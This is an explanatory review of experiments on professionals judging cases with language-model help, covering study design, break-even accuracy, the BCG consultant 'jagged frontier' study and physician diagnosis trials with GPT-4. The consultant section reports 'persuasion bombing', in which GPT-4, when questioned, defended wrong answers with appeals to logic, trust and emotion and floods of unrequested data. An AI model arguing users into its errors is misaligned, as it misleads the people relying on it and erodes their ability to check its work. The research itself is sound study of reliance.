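# Controlled Studies of Expert Judgment with Language-Model Assistants, and What They Imply for Military Analysts

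## How a controlled study measures judgment made with an AI assistant

In a controlled study of AI-assisted judgment, professionals work through the same cases with or without an AI system, and researchers compare their answers. Most such experiments since 2023 use a language model, an AI system such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude that learns from large amounts of text and answers written requests in prose. The participants have included consultants, physicians, lawyers and, in a few experiments, soldiers and intelligence analysts. They perform a judgment task, which means drawing a conclusion, such as a diagnosis, a recommendation or a forecast, from incomplete or conflicting evidence. The model serves as a decision-support system, meaning software that offers information or advice and leaves the decision to a person.

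Everyday use of a language model is a poor guide to its value. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can present fabricated material in the same fluent, confident prose as fact. A user who finds the tool helpful may therefore have little idea how often it misled them.

### Random assignment and the three conditions

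Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the language model, so that skill, experience and enthusiasm differ between the groups only by chance. If physicians in a hospital chose for themselves, younger or busier ones might be more likely to use the model, and a gap in diagnostic accuracy between users and non-users could reflect those differences instead of the model's effect. Researchers use statistical tests to estimate how large a gap chance alone could produce. A gap well beyond that is very likely the effect of the model, at least for these people on these cases. Randomization does not show whether the effect would be the same for other people on other cases.

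A full study has three conditions. Experts work without the model in the unassisted condition and with it in the assisted condition, and in the model-alone condition researchers score the model's own answers to the cases. Many studies leave out the model-alone condition, so they can't show whether assisted experts did better than the model would have done alone. A physician who copied every answer from a very accurate model would beat a physician working without it, and this would look like successful collaboration even though the first physician had contributed nothing.

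Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two claims that readers tend to confuse. Human augmentation means that a person does better with the AI than without it. Human-AI synergy means that the pair does better than either one alone. The paper illustrates the difference with an experiment that used the same procedure on several tasks. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When they classified pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Assistance raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points on the reviews and 9 on the birds, but only the bird task showed synergy, because the AI alone was more accurate on the reviews than people using it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect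 that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

When law, ethics or safety requires a human decision, augmentation is a reasonable thing to measure, as Vaccaro and colleagues accept. But tests of synergy are still scarce. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of experiments with generative AI, only 171 of 1,955 measured effects came with a score for the AI alone, which a test of synergy requires.

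### Separate groups, or one person before and after advice

In a between-person design, each expert works in only one condition, and the researchers compare group averages. This is close to ordinary use, because the assisted group has the model from the start. However, the design does not show what an assisted expert would have answered alone. If a group with the model gets 70% of cases right and a group without it gets 65%, the advice may have corrected wrong answers in 7% of cases and replaced right answers with wrong ones in 2%, or it may have done so in 30% and 25%.

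In a before-and-after design, the expert answers, sees the model's advice and may then revise. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge and the AI as advisor. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured how well people's reliance on AI matched the quality of its advice. In 20 of them, people answered in this sequence. Twenty of the 22 also recruited novices, so these measures have mostly been used on people with no professional stake or training in the task.

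The informative cases are those in which the expert and the model disagree and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible results. An expert who was right and receives wrong advice can keep the original answer (correct self-reliance) or switch to the wrong one (over-reliance). An expert who was wrong and receives right advice can switch to the right answer (correct AI reliance) or keep the wrong one (incorrect self-reliance).

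In an invented example, an expert judges 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 70 right by herself, while the model gets 80 right. Both are right on 60 cases and both are wrong on 10, so they disagree on the other 30. The model is right in 20 of those and she is right in 10. She switches to the model's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where it is right and 4 of the 10 where it is wrong, so she finishes with 70 + 12 − 4 = 78 correct. That is better than she did alone but slightly worse than the model did alone. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula for a common measure called the switch fraction, which is the share of disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer. Hers is 16 out of 30, or 53%. Because that figure combines useful and harmful switches, researchers also calculate how often the person took the advice when it was right (12 of 20 here) and how often they resisted it when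 it was wrong (6 of 10).

Asking experts to answer before they consult the model may change the behavior under study. An expert who has already committed to an answer may think harder than she would with the model open, or may be reluctant to change her answer. People also sometimes improve their answers on a second look without advice, so a careful study includes a group who reconsider unaided.

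Over-reliance, which many researchers call automation bias, is accepting a machine's wrong advice when one's own judgment or the evidence would have been better. Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Ibrahim and colleagues trace both ideas to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Over-reliance and under-reliance are behaviors, while trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis warn that a questionnaire about trust does not show whether someone followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice.

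Some definitions count any acceptance of a wrong output as over-reliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) uses a stricter definition, which compares the advice with the answer the person would have reached alone. The two definitions differ on the 10 cases that the invented expert and her model both got wrong. She agrees with a wrong answer in these cases, but she had already reached it herself. The advice didn't make any of her correct answers wrong here, although it may well have made her more confident in her mistakes.

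### Scoring a judgment

To score a judgment as right or wrong, researchers need to know the correct answer. Many studies use vignettes, which are written cases often adapted from real ones with a known outcome, such as a patient whose biopsy later established the diagnosis. Researchers score each answer by comparing it with that outcome, called the ground truth.

A treatment plan or a legal memorandum contains too much for a simple check, and two good ones may differ. For such work, researchers write a rubric that lists elements and qualities with points for each. They then ask graders to apply it, preferably without telling them which answers were written with the model.

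Scoring work against a rubric and scoring it against ground truth, the known correct answer, can rank the same pieces of work in opposite orders. Graders using a rubric give points for structure, completeness and stated reasons, all of which a language model supplies whether or not the conclusion is sound. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which management consultants using GPT-4 solved one business case correctly less often than their unassisted colleagues, yet scored higher for the coherence of what they wrote. Ground-truth scoring, however, gives full credit to a lucky guess and none to careful reasoning from misleading evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that a language model's output can be partly correct, or can concern a question with no standard answer, and in these cases the advice cannot be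 scored as simply right or wrong.

Most professional judgment involves tasks that are complex or poorly defined, but many experiments use simple tasks, perhaps partly because these give clear results more easily. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 70% of experimental studies of generative AI rely on simple, well-defined tasks.

A score for assisted work also doesn't show how well the person would later do without the assistant. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48%. On a later exam without the tutor, the same students scored 17% below those who had never had it. Only a later unassisted test can detect this kind of effect, and Riva and colleagues observe that most of the evidence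 covers periods of minutes to weeks.

### The jagged frontier

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from the consultant experiment. It refers to the uneven boundary between tasks that a model does well and tasks that it does badly. Two tasks that seem equally difficult to a professional can fall on opposite sides. A task is inside a model's frontier if the model's output is good enough to help its user, and outside it otherwise. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that the models of the time were unexpectedly good at generating ideas, while some did poorly at basic mathematics.

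The frontier depends on the model and moves as models improve, so researchers have to test which side of it a task falls on. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran several rounds of pretests until each of their tasks fell on the intended side. This makes the contrast between helpful and harmful assistance sharp. Because the researchers picked the tasks, the study cannot show how much of a consultant's ordinary week falls on either side.

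### Break-even accuracy

That missing share decides whether assistance is worth having. Let *g* be the number of percentage points that assistance adds to experts' accuracy on cases where the model is right, and *l* the number that it takes away on cases where the model is wrong. Let *p* be the share of cases on which the model is right. Over many cases, the average change in accuracy is

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

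Assistance pays when this is above zero, that is, when *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *l*. Adding *p* × *l* to both sides gives *p* × (*g* + *l*) > *l*, and dividing by *g* + *l* gives

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. With invented values of *g* = 12 and *l* = 25, it is 25/37, or about 68%. A model that is right on 80% of cases would then raise the experts' accuracy by 4.6 points, and one that is right on 60% would lower it by 2.8 points. The break-even accuracy depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. It is 50% if the two are equal and 75% if the loss is three times the gain.

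The same calculation works for the invented expert and her 100 cases. On the 80 cases that the model got right, she went from 60 correct answers to 72, so *g* is 15 points. On the 20 that it got wrong, she went from 10 to 6, so *l* is 20 points. Her break-even accuracy is 20/35, or 57%, and at the model's actual accuracy of 80% the formula gives her 8-point gain. Break-even accuracy concerns only augmentation, meaning whether she does better with the model than alone. The model was well above that threshold, but her 78 correct answers with its help were still fewer than the 80 it got right by itself.

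Medical statisticians use the same algebra to decide whom to treat. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) explain in *Decision curve analysis revisited* that a physician should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds *L* / (*L* + *P*), where *L* is the loss from treating someone healthy and *P* is the profit from treating someone ill.

The break-even formula assumes that *g* and *l* both stay fixed as the model improves, and later experiments bear on both assumptions. A user who meets fewer errors may stop looking for them, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot, either of which would raise *l*. With *g* at 12 points and a model that is right on 80% of cases, *l* would have to rise from 25 points to 48 to cancel the benefit. At 90% it would have to reach 108, which is impossible, since nobody can lose more than 100 points of accuracy. On a plain count of right answers, then,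 a good enough model improves accuracy even when experts over-rely on it completely, provided that they still gain as much from it when it is right.

The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error that the model causes does *w* times the damage of one it prevents, the condition becomes *p* > *w* × *l* / (*g* + *w* × *l*). In the invented example, the threshold rises from 68% to 86% when *w* is 3, and to 95% when *w* is 10. Rousson and Zumbrunn show the same sensitivity in data on deaths from heart disease. They set a test's cutoff to maximize accuracy, and found that changing the relative weight of the two errors soon made the test do worse than treating everybody or treating nobody.

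In recent theoretical work, an AI's effect on a person's judgment depends on more than its accuracy. A person and an AI may draw on much the same information, and a person who overlooks this will take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, a mistake called correlation neglect. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), even a weak AI helps such a person as long as the overlap in information is below one half. Above one half, a weak AI makes the person's judgment worse, and the capability an AI needs in order to help rises with the overlap. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) adds that too little trust in the AI can partly make up for this double counting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment on perceptual judgments in which a less accurate AI could help people more than a more accurate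 one, if its stated confidence was a better guide to when it was right.

Evidence that the gain and the loss depend on circumstances predates language models. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone while watching its gauges for system failures. Some had automatic alerts that were right only 60% of the time. When the pilots had little else to do, every group caught every failure. Under a heavy workload, pilots with no alerts caught 92% of failures, pilots whose alerts mostly erred by missing failures caught 58%, and pilots whose alerts mostly erred by raising false alarms caught 42%. Wickens and colleagues cite earlier work that estimated such automation stops being useful below about 70% reliability. That figure is close to the invented 68% only by coincidence. The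 groups had only about ten pilots each, and an alarm on a gauge is much simpler to check than a page of argument.

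## The 2023 experiment with consultants: gains on most tasks, a loss on one

In May and June 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name. The 758 participants were about 7% of the consultants without managerial duties at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). On a set of tasks that GPT-4 handled well, consultants with the model produced better answers in less time than those without it. On one business case, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants with the model gave the wrong answer more than twice as often as those without it.

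The results first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, and *Organization Science*, a management journal, published the peer-reviewed version in March 2026. Some of the numbers changed between the two versions, and press reports from 2023 use the old ones.

### Recruitment, conditions and incentives

BCG invited consultants around the world to spend five hours on the study. Of the 852 who filled in an enrollment survey, 758 finished the experiment. The researchers sorted participants by gender, office location, time at the firm, native language and openness to new technology, then randomly assigned them to groups so that the groups would be similar in these respects. Each consultant did only one task, with 385 working on launching a new shoe and 373 on a case about a clothing company's brands.

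Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI, similar in kind to the main one, to measure their skill. For the main task, some consultants continued without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a "prompt engineering overview", a set of videos and documents on how to write requests that get good answers. Both AI groups used a chat tool built on the late-April 2023 version of GPT-4, and the tool recorded every request and reply. Of the consultants with access, 97.6% used it at least once, so comparing the conditions comes close to measuring the effect of using the model.

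Participants had professional reasons to try hard. Anyone who made an honest effort earned credit for an "office contribution", which counts toward the annual bonus. The bottom 5% of performers lost that credit, and BCG reported the top 20%'s results to their supervisors. The experiment did not reward speed, because the firm's reviews ignore how long work takes if it arrives on time. But consultants on the brand case could finish early, and some may have valued the free time.

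BCG professionals who had once held the same jobs as the participants wrote the tasks, and the firm uses versions of some of them to screen applicants. A task counted as inside the frontier if, in the pretests, GPT-4 produced useful, high-quality work from a straightforward request. For the task outside the frontier, Dell'Acqua and colleagues wanted one that consultants would do well and that GPT-4 would fail without extensive guidance. Their 2023 working paper reports that this task was difficult to design because the model "proved surprisingly capable".

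### Inside the frontier: launching a shoe

For the baseline task, consultants spent 30 minutes inventing a new drink. They then had 90 minutes to develop a shoe for a neglected market or sport, working through 18 subtasks that ran from first ideas to a press release. The subtasks tested creativity, analysis, writing and persuasion. One asked for at least ten product ideas, and another for a memo that would inspire employees. None of the subtasks had a single correct answer, so ten MBA students graded the work from 1 to 10 using simple rubrics, with three students grading each answer independently.

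| Shoe launch | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 130 | 129 | 126 |
| Average quality (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Subtasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last subtask | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |

GPT-4 raised average quality by 30%, and GPT-4 with the overview raised it by 34%. The overview's advantage was small, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 70 tries. Quality rose for all four types of subtask, and the gains held after the researchers controlled for spelling and grammar errors. Consultants without GPT-4 completed 82% of the subtasks, and those with it completed about ten percentage points more, which the abstract reports as a relative increase of 12.2%. Everyone had to stay for the full 90 minutes, so the researchers measured speed by the time taken to reach the long final question.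 Consultants with GPT-4 got there about a quarter sooner.

The working paper put the average gain in quality at 40%. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could be the great skill leveler for consultants, study shows* repeated the figure, as did a 2023 account by the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm. The published article puts the gain at about 32%, which is now the better figure to cite. A change in the human grading probably explains the difference. The working paper averaged two grades for each answer, from BCG staff or MBA students, while the article averages three, all from MBA students, and the unassisted group's score rose from 4.10 to 4.38. The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the answers, and the gains in its grades are the same in both versions, 1.22 points without the overview and 1.35 with it. That suggests the answers were the same and only the human grades changed.

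The gains are smaller under GPT-4's grades (17% and 19%) than under the human graders', partly because GPT-4 scored the unassisted work much higher (7.1 against 4.4).

#### Larger gains for weaker performers

In the working paper, consultants who had scored in the lower half on the drink task did 43% better on the shoe task with GPT-4, and those in the upper half did 17% better. The published gains are 31% and 11%, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, where several of the study's authors work. The institute reads the lower half's larger gain as a sign that AI can even out differences in skill.

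The comparison probably overstates that effect. It compares each half's score on the shoe task with its own earlier score on the drink task, and it covers only consultants who had GPT-4. Some people land in the lower half through bad luck and would do better the next time with or without AI, while some in the upper half were lucky and would do worse. The drink task was a weak guide to later performance, since one extra point on it went with only 0.17 of a point on the shoe task after allowing for the three conditions. Part of the gap between 31% and 11% would therefore have appeared without any model.

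This pattern doesn't hold in every setting. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of small-business owners in Kenya in which strong performers gained from AI advice, while weak ones tended to do worse when they followed it.

#### Grades from people who know shoes

MBA students aren't footwear specialists, and fluent prose might have impressed them more than it should have. To check, the researchers recruited five product or industrial design students with footwear design experience. They rated the creativity of every shoe idea from the opening subtask, one at a time and in random order, without knowing that AI was involved. Ideas from consultants with GPT-4 scored 12% higher than unassisted ones, and ideas from those who also had the overview scored 14% higher. Both gains are less than half of those in the MBA students' grades for the whole exercise, although the design students judged only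 creativity on one subtask.

Three of the five then graded the answers to all 18 subtasks, with two graders for almost every answer. The gains were about 36% with GPT-4 and 39% with GPT-4 plus the overview, slightly above the original estimates. The article presents this agreement as strong evidence that AI-written content does not systematically fool graders. The agreement does show that the result doesn't depend on one set of judges. But both sets judged written proposals for an imaginary product, so no grader could know which shoes would have sold.

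Consultants with GPT-4 produced better shoe ideas, but their ideas resembled one another more than those of consultants without it. The researchers measured this similarity with software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The answers from 100 ChatGPT sessions, in which the researchers pasted in the question and took whatever came back, were the most alike. The working paper used these sessions to measure variety and reported no quality scores for them, so the experiment can show augmentation but not synergy.

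### Outside the frontier: the brand case

The other 373 consultants advised the chief executive of Kleding, a fictional clothing company. In the baseline task they chose among its own stores, franchise stores and online sales as the channel to focus on for profit growth. In the main task they chose among its men's, women's and children's brands as the one to invest in to increase revenue. For each task they had up to 60 minutes to write a note of 500 to 750 words with a recommendation, reasons and suggested actions.

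The consultants worked from a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand and a file of interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete and, on its own, led to a plausible recommendation. But details in the interviews changed how the figures should be read, and the two sources together pointed to a different brand. GPT-4 recommended the wrong one when it received the instructions, the data and the interviews. Harvard's institute explains that the model processed the numbers correctly but missed the critical point in the interviews, so it failed at weighing evidence it already had.

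BCG consultants marked each recommendation as right or wrong. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 mark them too, and its marks matched the consultants' in more than 97% of cases.

| Brand case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84.4% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the note (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

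Consultants with GPT-4 were 13.9 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand, and those who also had the overview were 24.5 points less likely. Both estimates are imprecise because each group had only about 120 people. Based on the reported standard errors, the true loss could plausibly be about 4 to 24 points without the overview and about 14 to 35 points with it.

The researchers pooled the two AI groups and found that 159 of the 244 consultants with GPT-4 chose the right brand. That is 65.2%, about 19 percentage points below the 84.4% for consultants without AI. The share of wrong recommendations was about 35% with AI and 16% without. The abstract of the published article says that consultants with AI were "19% less likely" to be correct, but 19 is the difference in percentage points, and the relative fall is about 23%. The Decoder reported that consultants with AI did "nearly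 25 percent worse", which is close to both the relative fall and the 24.5-point drop in the overview group.

It is less certain that the overview made matters worse. If it had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 70.6% and 60.0% would still occur by chance about one time in twelve (p = 0.08), which is more often than the usual threshold of one in twenty allows. The overview didn't help, though the same material had slightly improved the shoe work.

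#### Faster and more convincing, even when wrong

Consultants with GPT-4 finished the brand case 18% sooner than those without it, and those with the overview finished 30% sooner. Every group averaged well under the hour, so the limit did not force anyone to hurry. The time saved and the lost accuracy may be connected, since consultants with a ready answer may have read the interviews less closely. The design can't establish that, because having the model affected how long consultants spent.

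Business students and BCG consultants from outside the experiment also scored the notes for clarity, persuasiveness and coherent reasoning. The researchers didn't tell them which brand was right. They scored notes written with GPT-4 18% higher than unassisted ones, and 25% higher if the writer also had the overview.

The improvement held for wrong answers too. Among unassisted consultants, notes with the right recommendation averaged 5.95 and notes with the wrong one averaged 5.33. GPT-4 added roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points to the wrong notes, after adjusting for baseline scores and other differences. A wrong note written with the model therefore scored around 7, about a point higher than a right note written without it. A little of this gap may come from differences between the consultants, because those who went wrong with GPT-4 probably include some good writers who would have found the right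 brand alone. Even so, a partner who judged these notes by how well they were argued would have had little chance of spotting the bad advice.

### How the consultants used GPT-4

The researchers used the tool's logs to measure how much of GPT-4's text survived in each answer submitted for the shoe launch. The measure counts the character edits that separate an answer from the closest reply the consultant had received, and runs from 0 for a complete rewrite to 1 for an exact copy. The most common average was about 0.87, which a consultant could reach by changing a few words. Consultants with the overview copied more than those without it, and people who copied more got better grades.

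The copying measure can't distinguish a consultant who pasted GPT-4's first reply from one who refined the output through many requests and pasted the finished version, so heavy copying need not mean that someone stopped thinking. Copying may still explain the overview's mixed record. If the training made people more willing to use GPT-4's text as it stood, it would have helped with the shoe, where the text was good, and hurt with the brands, where the recommendation was wrong. This is a guess, because the paper reports the copying measure only for the shoe launch.

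The working paper describes two ways in which the 244 consultants with GPT-4 divided the work on the brand case. "Centaurs" kept some parts of the job and gave others to the model. One of them worked out a recommendation alone, then gave GPT-4 the supporting facts and asked it to draft the memo. "Cyborgs" used the model at every step. They gave it a role to play, asked it to check its own output, pointed out contradictions and pushed back when they disagreed.

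*Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, a December 2025 working paper by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, adds a third style, the Self-Automators, for consultants who engaged with the model less deeply. On EdTech's *Interesting Reads This Week* (2026) reports that about 60% of the consultants were Cyborgs and 14% were Centaurs, which leaves roughly a quarter as Self-Automators, and cautions that the sample is narrow. According to Fortune (2026), Centaurs used their own judgment to evaluate the model's output and were not misled by its mistakes. Cyborgs sometimes accepted a wrong answer even after asking GPT-4 to check its work, because it justified the answer so confidently. Both groups wrote more persuasive notes than the Self-Automators.

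A separate analysis examined how GPT-4 responded when consultants questioned it. MIT Sloan, the business school of Katherine Kellogg, one of the original authors, reports that the analysis followed 72 BCG employees through the brand case and logged 4,339 prompts. The researchers sorted GPT-4's replies by persuasive tactic and called the overall effect "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes replies that appealed to logic, trust and emotion, and sometimes overwhelmed the user with unrequested data and analysis. Someone who checks a claim by asking the model that made it may become more confident in a wrong answer.

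Neither follow-up shows that a particular way of working caused better or worse decisions. Consultants chose their own working style, and careful ones may be more likely both to work as Centaurs and to read the interviews properly. The logs record what GPT-4 wrote after a challenge, but no comparison group received plainer replies, so the number of wrong recommendations caused by its rhetoric is unknown. MIT Sloan passes on suggestions for training and for interfaces that display the model's uncertainty or make users answer a few questions before they start. The consultant experiment tested only the prompting overview, which did not help on the task where using GPT-4 lowered performance.

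### What a single case can support

The 19-point loss was measured on only one business case, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge is "an inherent limitation". They argue that even one complex task beyond a model's abilities can do disproportionate damage if people rely too heavily on its output. That fairly describes what happened to these consultants, but it leaves open how often such tasks occur. The case took several rounds of pretesting to construct, so it is poor evidence that they are common.

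The experiment also doesn't provide enough data to use the break-even formula. It gives an estimate of the loss, *l*, for this one case. It gives no estimate of GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary work, *p*, and none of the gain, *g*, because the shoe subtasks had grades but no right answers. The experiment shows that assistance can hurt, but not whether a consultant who used GPT-4 for everything in 2023 would have done better overall than without it.

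The case was also easy for people working alone. Because 84% of unassisted consultants chose the right brand, wrong advice could lower accuracy a great deal. If only 40% had found the answer alone, the loss would probably have been smaller than 19 points. The researchers had deliberately looked for a task at which consultants would excel and the model would struggle. Assistance was likely to do the most harm on that kind of task, so the 19-point loss shouldn't be read as typical of everything GPT-4 got wrong.

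Another difficulty is that the experiment measured graded quality in the shoe launch, where it rose, and correctness in the brand case, where it fell. Since graders rewarded wrong answers in the brand case, the shoe launch answers might also contain undetected errors, such as a nonexistent market segment or a competitor that GPT-4 made up, if the graders didn't check for them. The published article justifies using both measures by noting that BCG itself judges open-ended writing by rubric and strategy cases by whether the answer is right. It also acknowledges that subjective grades may be biased. The design students' grades answer the objection that the MBA students were poor judges of shoes, but they are still opinions about quality.

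The article also concludes that professionals can't easily see where the frontier lies, but its evidence for this is indirect. Consultants who had good reason to be right, on a task close to their daily work, did worse with GPT-4 even though they were free to ignore it. The article reports no test of whether they could predict where GPT-4 would fail, and because each person did only one set of tasks, nobody moved from work that the model did well to a separate task that it did badly. The closest thing was the brand case, where GPT-4 wrote well and reasoned badly in the same note. That contrast fits the wider research, in which AI tends to help people more with creating content than with making decisions.

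The participants were early-career volunteers from BCG, which hires only about 1% of applicants. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that senior managers and people whose pay depends on speed might respond differently. Across all three conditions, consultants with a year or less at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely to solve the brand case, which is a reason to expect that experience matters.

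BCG helped design the tasks, collected the data and passed them to the researchers. Three co-authors were listed at its Henderson Institute, and a fourth, Karim Lakhani, advised the firm on AI strategy. Harvard Business School funded the study, and the team registered its design and main analyses in advance, which limits the scope for picking favorable results afterward. The registered plan did not mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail, so the frontier is better read as an interpretation of the results than as a hypothesis the experiment set out to test.

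All the results come from the April 2023 version of GPT-4. The 2026 article reports no rerun of the brand case with a later model, though it says a new model may bring any given task inside the frontier. A researcher with the original files could check this case without recruiting another 373 consultants, by giving the files to a current model many times and counting how often it picks the right brand. If it nearly always does, the case is no longer outside the frontier, and consultants who used that model would probably gain from it.

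Such a check would not measure how well consultants catch a model's errors. A better model would give them fewer wrong analyses, but measuring how well they catch the remaining ones would require an experiment that deliberately shows people errors.

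## Physicians with language models: trials since late 2023

In the brand case, many consultants accepted GPT-4's wrong answer. Trials with physicians have found the opposite failure, in which a model does very well alone but physicians who can consult it do hardly better than those who can't. The best-known example dates from the end of 2023, and later trials have tried to explain the failure or prevent it.

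### Fifty physicians and six cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American physicians, most of them in internal medicine. About half were attendings, who practice independently, and the rest were residents, who are still training in a specialty. Each had an hour to work through up to six cases. A random half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference service UpToDate. The other half had only their usual resources.

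The cases came from a set of 105, all based on real patients, that researchers have used since the 1990s to test diagnostic software. Nobody has published the set, so GPT-4 could not have seen it in training. The team chose cases with several plausible diagnoses, left out extremely rare diseases and replaced giveaway terms with plain descriptions. In one case, a 76-year-old man had pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walked, starting a few days after a procedure to widen a coronary artery. The diagnosis was cholesterol embolism, in which fragments of cholesterol break off and block blood vessels, according to The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article.

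For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored every part. Most of the points were for the lists of findings, and the final diagnosis earned at most two. A score of 76% is therefore the share of points earned, though press reports often make it sound like the share of patients diagnosed correctly.

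The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After allowing for differences between physicians and between cases, Goh and colleagues estimated the gain at 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. They designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so it is good evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against a modest one. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, but the plausible range (0.9 to 4.0) includes 1, which would mean no effect. Physicians with GPT-4 were not clearly faster either.

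The researchers also gave the six cases directly to GPT-4, three times each, and its median score was 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The trial found no synergy, and any augmentation was too small to distinguish from zero.

### What the model's own score can show

The physicians wrote their own questions to GPT-4. For the model-alone condition, the researchers wrote a prompt that contained the whole case and its questions, and refined it using published advice on prompting. GPT-4's 92% score therefore reflects skilled prompting. It shows that anyone with access to the model could have obtained the material for an excellent answer, but not that the physicians ever saw it.

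A physician who typed one narrow question got an answer to only that question. The 16-point lead may therefore combine two failures, since some physicians may never have obtained GPT-4's best answer and others may have read it and rejected it. Scoring the answers each physician received would separate the two. The researchers saved the chat transcripts, but the paper reports no such scores.

The estimate is also rough, because it rests on 18 answers to six cases, and the plausible range for the lead runs from 2 to 30 points. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of this evidence, notes that the comparison was exploratory. The scoring may also have favored the model, because GPT-4 can fill every box of a long form in seconds, while a physician with about ten minutes per case may leave out evidence she knows about.

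The 92% also does not show that GPT-4 could diagnose a patient who walked into a clinic, because clinicians had already questioned and examined these patients, ordered the tests and summarized what mattered. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

### Management decisions, where GPT-4 helped

Much of the same team ran a second trial between November 2023 and April 2024, on deciding what to do for a patient once the main facts are known. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians worked on up to five cases adapted from real ones. These decisions often have no single right answer. For example, if a scan happens to reveal a large lung nodule, an immediate biopsy may be sensible for a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may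 be sensible for one who has little time left to live.

Physicians received case information in stages and couldn't return to earlier answers. For each case, a panel of five experts agreed on a rubric that gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. Scores were low because nobody was likely to mention everything on the rubric, and a score of 40% was neither a pass nor a fail.

Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, and those with only the usual resources averaged 35.7%. The adjusted gain was 6.5 points, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 10.2. GPT-4 alone, prompted five times on each case, scored 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may explain some of their advantage. The gain was still 5.4 points after the researchers adjusted for time.

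Longer answers tended to earn more points, and adjusting for length cut the gain from 6.5 points to 3.7. A more serious weakness is that graders did not deduct points for wrong answers. A physician who copied a long list of good and harmful suggestions from GPT-4 would have gained points for the good ones and lost none for the harmful ones. One reviewer, who did not know which physicians had used the model, also rated every response for possible harm. He judged 4.2% of responses with GPT-4 and 2.9% of those without it highly likely to cause harm, while the shares with a medium likelihood were 8.5% and 11.4%. The paper's conclusion that there was little or no difference seems fair, although it depends on one person's ratings.

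Physicians in the second trial also gained about 12 points on the questions that tested diagnosis, so that trial doesn't support the conclusion that GPT-4 helps with management but not with diagnosis. The two trials may also be consistent with each other. Judging by their plausible ranges, gains as far apart as 2 points and 6.5 points would occur by chance about one time in five if the true effect were the same in both. If the difference is real, *Calibrated Reliance* suggests that it could come from the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way physicians used the model. The trials differed in at least the first three of these, so comparing them can't show which one mattered.

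### Changing an answer after seeing advice

Physicians in both trials had GPT-4 from the start, so neither trial shows how many of them changed their minds. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used a before-and-after design in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. In 2023 they showed 50 physicians a video of a patient who had felt strangely tired and short of breath after a morning walk. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about the case, and after each answer they got help from GPT-4 and could revise. For the first two questions everyone read the same prepared response, and for the last two they could ask the model whatever they liked.

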